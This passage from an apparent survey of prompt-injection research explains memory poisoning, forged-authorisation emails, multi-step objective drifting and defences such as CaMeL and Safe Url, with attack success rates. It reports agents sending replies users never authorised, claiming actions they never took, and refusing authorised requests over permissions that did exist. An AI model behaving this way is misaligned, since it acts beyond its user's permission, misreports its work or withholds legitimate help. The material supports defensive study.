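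The attacker could still reliably make models obey injected instructions, including models that had done well on the contest attacks. The test was easier for the attacker in one respect, because the injected instructions asked for harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, such as recording someone's vital signs during a conversation about tutoring, and a model might have refused something obviously harmful. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless actions to measure whether a model ignores strangers' instructions rather than whether it recognises danger, and they note that an attacker could combine harmless steps into a harmful result. They also switched off Gemini's external protections. All the models they attacked became much less resistant when a more capable model ran the attacker, so an agent that passes today's contests could become easier to hijack as attackers' models improve,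 even if the agent stays the same.

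## Agents that learn from their own experience in use

An agent can keep notes on earlier tasks and use them in later ones, as Kurakin and colleagues' attack system does. The agent adapts by growing warier through use, without anyone retraining its model.

### How an agent learns without retraining

Before each task, software around the model searches the saved notes and adds the most relevant notes to the text the model reads. They may be examples of past attacks, rules drawn from those attacks, or facts about what the user allows. Suppose Marta's assistant sends a file to a stranger and she tells it this was a mistake. It could save a rule to ask her before sending financial documents to a new address, and the rule would apply to the next email the assistant reads.

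Unlike a developer's update, a note usually protects only the agent that holds it, and only if the search finds the note and the model follows it. However, Marta can read, correct or delete a note, which she can't do with a model's weights. Notes can also cover preferences that no developer could know, such as whether she lets her assistant share project files with outside consultants.

Weng and colleagues' system learns from its user's reports. Each note describes what the attacker wanted the agent to do, how the attacker tried to persuade it and how the request related to the user's task. The note also gives a rule for how the agent should respond and specifies when the rule does and doesn't apply. If the user complains that the agent blocked something legitimate, the system adds an exception.

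*Self-Evolving Defense* describes a system that learns without reports from the user. After each task, a separate call to the same model judges whether the agent did any harm. If the agent did, the system turns the failure into a rule and groups that rule with related ones under a more general rule.

### Evidence that experience helps

Ordinary requests can make an agent more careful, even if none of them is an attack. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 300 scenarios in which a user lets an agent handle one kind of request from a particular sender. The sender makes between one and ten such requests, then one that goes beyond what the user allowed. The earlier requests reduced the share of excessive requests that the agent carried out from 29.9% to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 32.2% to 24.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 36.2% to 24.5% for GPT-5.4. The models still carried out at least 93% of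 permitted requests, so they had not simply become reluctant to act.

Claude's rate fell by about three-quarters and Gemini's by only a quarter, so the benefit depends a lot on the model. The test was also fairly easy, because the agent had its history in the same conversation and didn't have to save or find it, and because no one was trying to deceive it.

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reports a similar benefit under attack. In its tests, an attacker tried to make an agent use the wrong patient's ID. When the agent consulted only three memories at a time, it stored about 99% of the false entries but almost never acted on them, because its existing correct examples still guided it.

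Memory is especially useful when the user has never stated the relevant rule. Weng and colleagues wrote 160 attacks in which the harmful request seems to be part of the job. For example, a user asks an agent to handle requests for a report, and someone outside the company asks for a copy. The user would have wanted to approve that first, but didn't say so. An undefended agent using GPT-4o-mini obeyed 99.4% of these attacks. A defence that checks each action against a plan for the task only lowered the rate to 98.8%. With Weng and colleagues' system, the rate was 2.5%, and the agent still completed 99.0% of its legitimate tasks.

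The system also learned quickly. Across all of Weng and colleagues' tests, the published averages imply that only about 4% of attacks succeeded after the first five. By the end, the system stored an average of 2.44 notes per agent. But the attacks came from a fixed set, and nobody revised them in response to what the agent had learned. The experiment also supplied up to ten reports of successful attacks for each agent. A real user might not notice that many successful attacks, particularly if the agent's reply leaves out what it did.

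### What happens when the attacks change

A memory of past attacks is of little use if it matches only their exact wording. When Weng and colleagues replaced their structured notes with the exact text of earlier attacks, the attack success rate in the cases with unstated rules rose from 2.5% to 100%.

*Self-Evolving Defense* shows the benefit of general rules step by step. When the agent only stored examples of successful attacks, one adaptive jailbreak still succeeded 42.3% of the time. Turning the examples into rules cut this to 28.1%, and grouping those rules under more general ones, as the full system does, cut it to 17.8%. The attacks that still worked took a median of 11.5 rounds, compared with three against the undefended agent. The system's developers warn that it may do worse against attacks that differ substantially from those it has seen.

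*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), which describes a competing approach, objects that a system of this kind can store an attack only after meeting it, and then generalises only weakly to variants. In *Membrane*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a guard with a memory can learn after a new kind of attack arrives. The guard decides whether to pass each request on to an agent. It first learned from five kinds of jailbreak, then received a stream of a sixth kind mixed with harmless requests. The table shows results near the end of the stream for a guard that stopped learning before the stream began and for one that kept learning.

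| New kind of jailbreak | Harmful tasks let through: memory frozen | Harmful tasks let through: still learning | Harmless tasks refused: memory frozen | Harmless tasks refused: still learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive rewriting (PAP) | 73.9% | 34.5% | 5.1% | 17.0% |
| Repeated refinement (PAIR) | 42.0% | 23.2% | 4.0% | 10.7% |
| Branching search (TAP) | 27.8% | 14.3% | 9.1% | 15.1% |
| Nested instructions (ReNeLLM) | 31.2% | 1.8% | 7.4% | 13.0% |
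| Altered characters (FlipAttack) | 33.0% | 6.5% | 8.0% | 17.6% |
| Self-taught strategies (AutoDAN-Turbo) | 53.4% | 39.9% | 4.5% | 9.4% |

On average, learning from the new attack cut the share of harmful tasks the guard let through from 44% to 20%, but raised the share of harmless tasks it refused from 6% to 14%. The guard learned best when the attack had an unusual form, such as altered characters. It had more trouble with attacks written as ordinary, persuasive prose, which are closer to the social engineering that OpenAI sees in real injections.

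These results may be somewhat optimistic. Each harmful request was paired with a similar harmless one, so the guard could learn to tell them apart. An agent in use would have to find or invent such pairs. The attacks also didn't adapt to the guard as it learned.

### When an attacker writes the memories

If an agent learns from what it reads, an attacker can try to teach it something false. Spam filters had this weakness long before agents did. SpamBayes, for example, is a filter that learns from its user's mail. In 2008, Blaine Nelson and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of its training messages could make it useless by sending spam full of ordinary words. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to block legitimate mail.

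Companies are already trying to influence what AI assistants remember. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to plant promotional claims in an assistant's memory. Many of the links were behind buttons for summarising a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in that asked for the summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were legitimate businesses, including some in health and finance, and free software made such buttons easy to add.

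Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many succeeded. It also found that some behaviours reported earlier no longer worked. But the method avoids the common defence of separating the user's words from a stranger's. The instruction arrives as if the user had typed it, so even an agent that made this distinction perfectly would obey.

Planted memories can do more than promote a product. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) added text to documents such as news articles and legal filings to make assistants save false memories about their users. They then tested whether agents acted on such memories in a new conversation without the document. The table covers 200 false memories meant to change an agent's actions. The last column gives the share of related tasks in which the agent, once it had retrieved the false memory, acted on it.

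| Model | Attacks that planted the false memory | Related tasks in which the agent acted on it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 60% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved the false memories, but it usually acted on one that was already in its memory. Resistance to an outside document evidently doesn't carry over fully to the agent's own notes. This limits what retraining can achieve, because a retrained model that rejects the original document may still act on a false memory that an earlier version saved from it.

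Sonnet was less resistant to false memories about a user's preferences and beliefs, which the attack planted 64.2% of the time. When the researchers tried some attacks on the public websites for ChatGPT and Claude, 24 of 25 worked on each. They had picked attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the result confirms that the problem exists in real products but is little evidence of how common it is.

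A false memory can do harm only after the agent retrieves it. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, a system that selected relevant memories retrieved the false ones for at least 94% of related tasks but for no more than 18% of unrelated ones. If the false accountant planted a new address for Marta's bank statements, her assistant might behave normally for months, until she next asked it to send them.

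Defences against planted false memories had mixed results. Instructions optimised by software cut the rate at which Kimi saved false memories about preferences and beliefs to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% when the attacker adapted to the instructions. Marking outside text as untrusted held up much better on Kimi, although DeepSeek still saved most of the false memories with the same marking.

### Attacks that unfold over many steps

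An attacker who can influence an agent repeatedly may not need an obviously harmful instruction. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in 28 simulated settings with attacks that develop over several steps. In objective drifting, text on successive web pages gradually shifts the agent's aim, for example from finding the cheapest product to favouring a brand. In task injection, plausible intermediate steps lead the agent from its proper task to a harmful one. In memory poisoning, false notes about the user's habits make a later unsafe action seem normal. The table compares the share of test cases in which each attack succeeded with the share for a conventional injection, which demands the harmful action outright.

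| Model | Injection in one step | Injection over several steps | Objective drifting | Memory poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% | 92.2% | 48.0% |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% | 67.4% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% | 79.2% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% | 73.7% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% | 15.8% | 67.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% | 38.8% |

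Memory poisoning succeeded at least a third of the time against every model, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which resisted all the task injections. Tests using only one-step injections would have made Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 look nearly immune. All these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may do better.

Defences that check incoming text also worked less well against memory poisoning. A detector for malicious instructions cut the average success rate of the multi-step injections from 54% to 12%, but it cut the rate for memory poisoning only from 51% to 38%. Repeating the user's request at each step worked better against memory poisoning, reducing its average success rate to 32%.

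Some filters fail because they never see the stored text. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), a planted rule made agents leak data in 319 of 360 runs without a defence. With each of four defences that did not examine the memory, the count was 320. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) adds that checking each message separately can miss an attack that becomes harmful only when an innocent question is combined with a poisoned memory. It therefore proposes repairing the memory.

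An attacker does not always need repeated interactions with the agent. *InjecMEM* (2026) reports that a single interaction could plant a memory that survived later harmless conversations, with success rates of up to 76.6%.

Patience could still help an attacker, because the experience that made agents more careful in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's test could also mislead them. The two researchers warn that someone who shapes an agent's early dealings may influence what it thinks the user allows, and exploit that belief later. The false accountant could send Marta real-looking invoices for weeks before asking for anything unusual. The researchers did not test such an attacker, though the results for objective drifting suggest that gradual influence can work on some models.

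### When memory helps the defender more

An agent's resistance to manipulation depends greatly on who can add to its memory. Weng and colleagues' system creates a new rule only after the user confirms that an attack succeeded, so a stranger's email can't add one directly. The system also removes names and addresses from the conditions for applying the rule. The assistants that Pulipaka and colleagues tested save whatever seems useful about the user, including claims from documents, so anyone who can get an assistant to read a document can try to write to its memory.

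What a memory can make the agent do also matters. Choi and colleagues poisoned their guard's memory with entries that described harmless requests as dangerous. When these made up 20% of the memory and the attacker could write them directly, the guard refused 32.1% of harmless requests, up from 10.8%. Entries meant to make it accept harmful requests had almost no effect, and the guard never let through more than 2.5% of those requests. Much of this is probably because the guard treats memories as background information and still makes its own decision. Choi and colleagues did not test an attacker who also knew the guard's instructions.

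A sensible rule is that unverified memories can make an agent more cautious but never give it new permissions. If Marta's assistant followed this rule, the false accountant could not use a planted note to authorise a new address. He could still make the assistant refuse legitimate requests, as Nelson's attacker made a spam filter block ordinary mail. These refusals may be a serious nuisance, but they are usually easier to notice and undo than a leak of bank statements.

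#### Verified sources

Recording where each memory came from can prevent some of this disruption. When Choi and colleagues gave unverified entries a tenth of the usual weight in the search, the guard stopped retrieving the poisoned ones, and its refusals of harmless requests returned to 10.8%. But true lessons from unverified sources also have little effect until someone checks them. The recorded source must also be correct. The links that Microsoft found would defeat a system that trusted everything in the user's message box, so the software would need to distinguish text the user typed from text a link supplied.

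Even lessons that an agent draws from its own mistakes need checking. In one test of *Self-Evolving Defense*, an agent completed 66.9% of harmless tasks with no memory, 64.7% with a fixed set of rules and 63.1% when it kept learning. Its judge had misclassified some legitimate actions as harmful, and the resulting rules blocked similar tasks, even though no attacker was involved. More worryingly, *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) found that when guards write their own safety tools, those tools systematically contain hidden vulnerabilities, even when the system has optimised them for safety. The paper recommends an independent audit of each new tool.

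#### Memories that expire

Microsoft advises users to review what their assistants have stored, delete suspicious entries and clear the memory from time to time. Automatic expiry would do some of this for them. Suppose Marta sends her bank statements once a quarter and her assistant deletes unconfirmed addresses after 30 days. A false address planted on a random day would have about a one-in-three chance of still being there when she next sent her statements. The attacker could improve his odds by planting it again every month, but each new email would give Marta or a filter another chance to catch it.

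Expiry would also erase useful lessons if applied to everything, and an attacker could wait until the agent forgot a trick. It would therefore make sense to keep warnings longer than permissions, because when a permission expires, the assistant only has to ask Marta again.

#### Warnings shared between users

An agent that learns only from its own user gives little protection against mass attacks. If an attacker sends one email to each of a million people, no assistant sees the trick twice. This kind of learning is much more useful against an attacker who keeps targeting the same person, which is the situation that most worries sceptics of adaptation.

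Shared warnings could help in both situations, because one user's bad experience would protect the others. Weng and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the benefit. They asked three volunteers to write a few starting rules for each kind of agent, using only general knowledge of security. Agents that began with these rules fell for an average of 2.0% of 80 attacks, or one to two each, while agents that began with none fell for about five. However, the rules made agents less useful in some tests. Users also want different things, so a warning that suits Marta might stop someone else's agent from doing its job.

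*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a guard that regularly searches for new research on jailbreaks and adds what it finds to its knowledge without human help. This could protect an agent from a published attack before anyone uses it on that agent. But attackers can publish too, and a false warning in a shared memory would affect every agent that relied on it. A company that ran a shared memory as a service would have to check each warning before passing it on, which would make the service slower and more like the safeguard updates that developers already release.

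## Forged context and the claim that some manipulation cannot be learned away

An agent can learn to resist an attack only if something distinguishes the attack from a legitimate request. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that some attacks have no such distinguishing feature. If someone emails that Marta has approved a payment and her assistant can't check, a true email and a false one may look exactly the same. The two researchers made this argument informally in May 2026 and added a proof when they revised their paper in November.

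### When an action is appropriate

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian build their argument on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, whether information should be shared depends on the norms of the setting as well as on the information itself. A doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist, for example, but not to the patient's employer. Five parameters describe each flow of information, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply them to any action an agent might take.

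| Parameter | Question for the agent | The request for Marta's bank statements |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who is really asking? | Her accountant, or someone posing as him |
| Receiver | Who will get the result? | Whoever controls the outside address |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake? | Marta's |
| Information type | What data or action does the request involve? | Sending private financial records |
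| Transmission principle | On what authority would the agent act? | Marta's consent, if she gave it |

The false accountant falsifies the last parameter when he claims that Marta has already agreed. This is a factual claim, so a defence that scans for commands may not flag it. If it were true, sending the statements would be proper. Cruder injections also falsify a parameter. Text that imitates a message from the developer, for instance, gives the agent a false sender.

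An attacker can also leave all five parameters accurate and try to influence the agent's judgment instead. An email might say that an important client will leave unless someone confirms a meeting today. If that is true, confirming the meeting serves the user's interests.

Whether an instruction in a document is legitimate also depends on what the user asked for. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that asks the reader to send a report to a certain address. That sentence is a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, but only text to summarise if the user asked for a summary.

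False claims of authority have worked on a real product. In 2025, outside researchers showed OpenAI an email that looked like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring. The email claimed that the recipient's assistant had full authorisation to process employee records. In testing, the attack worked against ChatGPT half the time when the user asked for detailed research on the day's emails.

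### Tests on an email assistant

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested models acting as an email assistant that could read messages and send replies. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in only one clause. One email claimed that someone had already authorised the assistant to reply, while the other merely invited a reply.

They first checked whether two of Meta's filters could tell the versions apart, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a filter rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen neutral email. A perfect filter scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Prompt Guard scored 0.43, slightly worse than guessing, and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59.

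The filters had little chance of doing well. The researchers had kept typical injection wording out of both versions, and the filters received only the email, but whether the claim was true depended on what the user had said. Even a filter that detected every claim of approval could not have separated the false ones from the true ones.

The researchers then gave the emails to Llama 3.3 and to MetaSecAlign, a version of the same model trained to resist injections. Both models had standing instructions to send emails when appropriate and not to ask the user first. The table shows how often each model sent a reply.

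| Model | User asked only to read or summarise: neutral email | User asked only to read or summarise: false claim | User authorised replies: neutral email | User authorised replies: false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| MetaSecAlign | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

Safety training made the model much more likely to send a reply the user had not authorised. The false claims explain little of this, because they raised the rate by only about four percentage points for Llama and three for MetaSecAlign. The main problem was that both models often replied when the user had asked only for a summary. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training may have taught MetaSecAlign to ignore familiar injection patterns without teaching it whose permission it needs.

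The training also made the model worse at reporting attacks. In a separate test on 4,300 injections written by people, neither model sent an email, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections to the user, while MetaSecAlign flagged only 54.6%.

### An attacker that improves its lies

The researchers next used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write attacks against an assistant that ran on the same model. The user again asked for something that didn't involve sending email. The attacker had the assistant's standing instructions, and after each failure it received a third model's description of how the assistant had interpreted the false claim. In each of 150 scenarios, the attacker had three separate runs of up to 15 emails.

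The attack succeeded in 145 of 150 scenarios (96.7%), while the original, unrevised emails succeeded in one (0.67%). The attacker usually did not need much persistence, since its first email worked in 61.4% of cases.

The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user. In one scenario, a human resources officer wanted a manager to confirm her team's training. The original email said that a colleague had cleared the assistant to reply, and the assistant warned the manager that it had received no such permission from her. When the attacker made the permission appear to come from the manager, the assistant reported it as something she had said. It still withheld the confirmation twice, once because the supposed permission seemed too vague to cover a formal record. The attacker's third email made the permission more specific, and the assistant sent the confirmation.

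The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, since a plausible lie about the user's wishes doesn't depend on the quirks of one model. They succeeded 63.3% of the time against GPT-5.4, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro. Most attacks from the public contests succeeded much less often when organisers replayed them on strong models.

Attacks that relied on persuasion rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded 79.0% of the time against GPT-5.2, even though the assistant's instructions in this test told it to check with the user when unsure. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat the 79.0% figure cautiously because the attacker sometimes broke its rules and invented an approval.

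Some failures involved no lie. In 100 further scenarios, a colleague's email contained one request that the user had authorised and one that the user had not, which was to write to someone outside the company. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the unauthorised request 6% of the time, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4 and 65% for GPT-5.2. When the user said that outside messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two, so clearer instructions can prevent most mistakes of this kind.

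### The proof

The proof compares two situations. In one, Marta has approved the request and the agent should act. In the other, an attacker has forged the approval and the agent should refuse. In both, the agent has made every check available to it and has the same information, including its memory, its conversation with Marta and the results of the checks.

An agent's decision can depend only on the information it has. If it acts with probability p in one situation, it must also act with probability p in the other. It therefore carries out the attack with probability p and refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − p:

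P(carries out the attack) + P(refuses the genuine request) = p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of these errors has a probability of 50% or more. An agent that always makes the same decision on the same information is certain to make one of them. Retraining can change p, but it can't lower the probability of both errors unless it leads the agent to gather or notice information that differs between the two situations.

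Suppose Marta's assistant receives 1,000 claims of approval a year that it cannot check. Of these, 990 are genuine and ten are forged, and nothing distinguishes them. The table shows the expected results for different values of p.

| Chance that the assistant acts (p) | Forged requests carried out | Genuine requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | 99 |
| 50% | 5 | 495 |
| 10% | 1 | 891 |
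| 0% | 0 | 990 |

The best choice depends on how much a successful forgery costs compared with a wrong refusal. If each wrong refusal costs Marta $5 and each successful forgery costs her $200, always acting costs $2,000 a year and always refusing costs $4,950. If each forgery costs $20,000 instead, always acting costs $200,000 and always refusing still costs $4,950, so refusing is better. Any p between 0% and 100% gives a total between those of the two policies, so a partly suspicious assistant never does better than the better policy.

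Suppose the assistant can search Marta's sent mail, and the search confirms 80% of the genuine approvals and none of the forged ones. If it acts only on the confirmed requests, it accepts 792 genuine ones and no forgeries, and wrong refusals fall from 990 to 198.

### Persistence and undetectable lies

Developers have two answers to the argument that an attacker needs to succeed only once. They can make each attempt less likely to work, or they can catch attackers who keep trying. Neither helps much against a lie the agent cannot detect. If Marta's assistant acts on every unchecked claim of approval, the fake accountant needs only one email, so a limit on repeated attempts would not affect him.

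Persistence also doesn't help the attacker if the assistant always refuses such claims, because the thousandth email fails for the same reason as the first. But the assistant then also refuses people whose requests are genuine. Against this kind of attack, giving the agent a way to check the claim helps more than training it on another thousand forgeries.

### Whether agents really face identical cases

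The theorem does not show that two such situations exist for any particular agent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that whether they do depends on what the agent can verify and what the attacker controls, though they expect such cases to become more common as agents become fully autonomous. If a trusted source correctly tells the agent whether Marta approved the request, the two situations no longer look the same and the theorem doesn't apply to them.

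Their experiments don't show that such cases are common either. The attacker's most common lie was that the user had written an earlier message, which a real assistant might have been able to check by looking in the user's sent mail. The assistant in the test had only a tool for sending, and it was instructed not to ask. The 96.7% shows how easily a model can mistake a stranger's words for its user's. But the researchers didn't test cases where the user really had written the earlier message, so the experiment didn't measure how many genuine requests a more suspicious assistant would refuse.

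Some readers took the argument to prove more than it does. *The Prompt Injection Impossibility* (2026), a blog post from June, presented it as one of two formal proofs that prompt injection "cannot be fully solved", though the argument was still informal at the time. The other proof, in *The Defense Trilemma* by Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), covers a narrower kind of defence, software that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. Such software cannot make every output safe if it leaves safe prompts unchanged and always rewrites similar prompts in similar ways. Prompts can shade gradually from safe to unsafe, so software that leaves every safe prompt unchanged must also leave some prompts on the boundary unchanged.

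Bhatt and colleagues state that their result does not rule out training a safer model, blocking suspicious prompts or having a person review them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem applies to all three defenses, but only when the information available for the decision is the same in both situations.

### A test with identical requests

The closest thing to an empirical test of the theorem is *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, November 2026), which gave ten models 135 pairs of requests to agents in a simulated consulting firm. In each pair, the same request was authorised in one case and unauthorised in the other. The researchers varied whether the model received the information that distinguished the two cases. This information took two forms: a label on each document that gave its author and whether the system had verified that author, and a list of permitted actions.

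The table gives the average rate of each error, calculated from the published results for pairs.

| Information given to the model | Unauthorised requests carried out | Authorised requests not completed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 59.9% | 39.1% | 99.0% |
| Verified source labels | 45.5% | 36.8% | 82.3% |
| Lists of permitted actions | 16.7% | 39.0% | 55.7% |
| Both | 14.5% | 37.1% | 51.6% |

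With neither kind of information, the two requests in each pair looked identical to the model, and the error rates added up to almost exactly the 100% that the theorem predicts. With both kinds, the sum fell by nearly half, and the share of pairs that a model got completely right rose from 5.8% to 49%.

Almost all the improvement came from refusing more unauthorised requests. Models still failed to complete more than a third of the authorised ones, even when they had the information they needed. In 22% of a sample of 500 such failures, the model refused because the material was sensitive, without mentioning permission. In 12%, it refused, claiming that an authorisation was missing. Some other failures occurred because the test stopped after five turns. The theorem can't explain these errors, so better training might remove many of them.

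Models also struck the balance very differently. With both kinds of information, Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorised requests but refused only 32% of unauthorised ones. GPT-5.4 and three other models refused at least 98% of unauthorised requests but completed only 33% to 61% of authorised ones. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro both refused more than 90% of unauthorised requests and completed more than 70% of authorised ones.

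Developers could start by giving agents more of this information. Siu and colleagues examined four related open-source systems for running agents and found that none gave the model a stable identifier for the user or a list of what the user may do. In those systems, many cases look identical to the model only because the software around it omits the facts that distinguish them.

### What checking can miss

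Verified labels help only if they are correct. Chang and colleagues note that they can fail when the attacker works inside the organisation or the system marks an untrusted source as trusted. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) describes a case in which software that shortens long conversations quoted some text, and the system then labelled the quotation as the user's. A warning can also disappear as agents pass information along. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) studies what happens when a claim reaches the next agent without the note that it is unverified.

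*ContextLure* (2026) argues that knowing where information came from does not establish permission to act on it, so a correct source label may not be enough. For example, Marta's real accountant could ask for something she never agreed to, and his address would still pass every check.

Agents often fail to check claims even when they can. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents against an AI impostor who pressured them in conversations about payments and private information. In some tasks the agent could contact people who would expose the lie, in others checking was impossible, and in the hardest ones accomplices had taken over the contacts and confirmed the impostor's story. Every standard model verified less than a third of the claims it could have checked. In the Chinese version, attacks succeeded in 16.9% of tasks against GPT-6 and 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, the least resistant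 model. Agents also sometimes claimed to have done things, such as calling the police, without using the tool for it.

A safety prompt reduced the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 0.6%, which shows how much an agent can improve without any new way to check whether a request is genuine. But the benchmark contained only attacks, so it didn't measure how many genuine requests GPT-5.4 would refuse with the same prompt. When the impostor also used injected instructions, the attack success rate with the safety prompt was still 45.0%.

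Asking the user is a more direct check, but its value depends on what the user sees. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a web page with a button labeled as saving a draft that instead transfers $5,000. If the agent bases its confirmation request on the label, the user will probably approve. If the request shows the amount and recipient, the user can spot the problem and refuse. If the agent asks too often, though, users may start approving requests without reading them.

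An agent's inability to tell a forged request from a genuine one matters less when it can give both the same answer without harm. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) counts a disclosure as a leak only if a genuine request could not have obtained the same information. Suppose Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An injection that obtains only the calendar causes no leak, because an honest request would have obtained it too, but disclosing a private reset code as well would be a leak.

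### The cost of suspicion

Attackers can also exploit an agent that refuses whatever it can't verify. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) tested planted text meant to make agents refuse legitimate work, and found that instructions to be cautious backfired most on the models that were most robust to begin with. A competitor could plant such text to stop a company's agent from processing orders, without persuading it to do anything harmful.

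Refusals can also hurt people who are telling the truth. In a test described in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a researcher emailed two agents from his own address, claimed to be someone else and said an impostor had taken over that person's accounts. Both agents refused to help, which was correct because the story was false, but neither seriously considered that it might be true. A real victim locked out of their usual account might have to send a very similar email, and the agents would probably refuse that too.

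People face the same limit, since the proof doesn't rely on anything specific to AI. A human assistant who reads the same forged message and can't reach Marta must also choose between trusting it and refusing it. Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impostor scams in 2025, according to Federal Trade Commission figures that He, Han and colleagues cite.

OpenAI's prediction that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a person is compatible with the theorem. Such a model might notice inconsistencies that a person would miss, or think of a record to check. OpenAI nevertheless compares agents to customer service workers who can issue refunds. Employers expect some customers to mislead these workers, so they use ordinary software to cap refunds, which limits the loss from a convincing lie.

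## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

A refund cap limits the loss even when the worker believes the lie. Developers who use such limits accept that someone will eventually fool the agent, and try to make each success worth little. In the earlier example, a mass attack that earned $500 per success was profitable if more than 0.2% of tries succeeded. If ordinary software caps each loss at $50, the attacker needs a success rate above 2%. The cap discourages this attacker as much as making the agent ten times harder to fool would. The total needs a limit too, because someone who can repeat a $50 fraud 1,000 times still takes $50,000.

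OpenAI decides where to put such limits in ChatGPT by looking for sources and sinks. A source is anything an attacker can use to influence the agent, such as an email or a web page. A sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. An attack needs both, but an agent that can't read strangers' text is of little use, so guarding the sink often makes more sense.

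### Checking links before the agent opens them

Most attacks that OpenAI sees on ChatGPT try to make it send private information from a conversation to someone else. Opening a link can do this, because the web address can contain the information and the site's owner can read it in their records. OpenAI's safeguard, Safe Url, looks for requests that would transmit something the agent learned in the conversation. It either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to try another way.

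According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), the check uses an index of addresses that are already public, which OpenAI builds without access to users' conversations. The agent can open these addresses automatically. An address that an attacker has made up to carry Marta's data is unlikely to be in the index, however cleverly the attacker persuaded the agent to open it. A list of trusted sites would not be enough, partly because a trusted site can forward visitors to another one.

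The check guards only one sink, and OpenAI warns that it does not make a page's contents trustworthy. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a blog post by a researcher who reported the problem to OpenAI in 2023, calls the check "a significant improvement" but says that small leaks are still possible. The check also protects only the OpenAI products that use it, and an earlier version was missing from ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps.

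### CaMeL fixes the plan before anyone reads the data

CaMeL applies similar controls to all of an agent's tools. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with a request to find some meeting notes and send a summary to an employee. Suppose Marta asks her assistant to send such a summary to her colleague Ben, and a stranger has hidden a line in the notes that tells AI assistants to email the notes to an outside address.

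1. A planning model receives Marta's request and a description of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to Ben.
2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program. It stores the notes in a variable, so the planning model never reads them.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary. The hidden line may fool this model into writing a bad summary, but the model can't send anything.
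4. The interpreter records where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Before it sends the summary, it checks that the rules allow Ben to receive information from those notes.

The stranger can't add a step, because the planning model wrote the whole program before any model read his text. The final check matters when untrusted text supplies part of an action. If Marta had asked the assistant to send the summary to whoever the notes named as project leader, the stranger could have inserted his own address. The program would have run as planned, and only the check on the recipient would have stopped him.

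The false accountant would also have failed. Marta had asked only for a list of messages that needed an answer, so the program would have contained no step that sends anything.

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks "with provable security", while an undefended agent solved 84%. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports no successful injections of the kind CaMeL was designed to stop. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

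### FIDES labels the data

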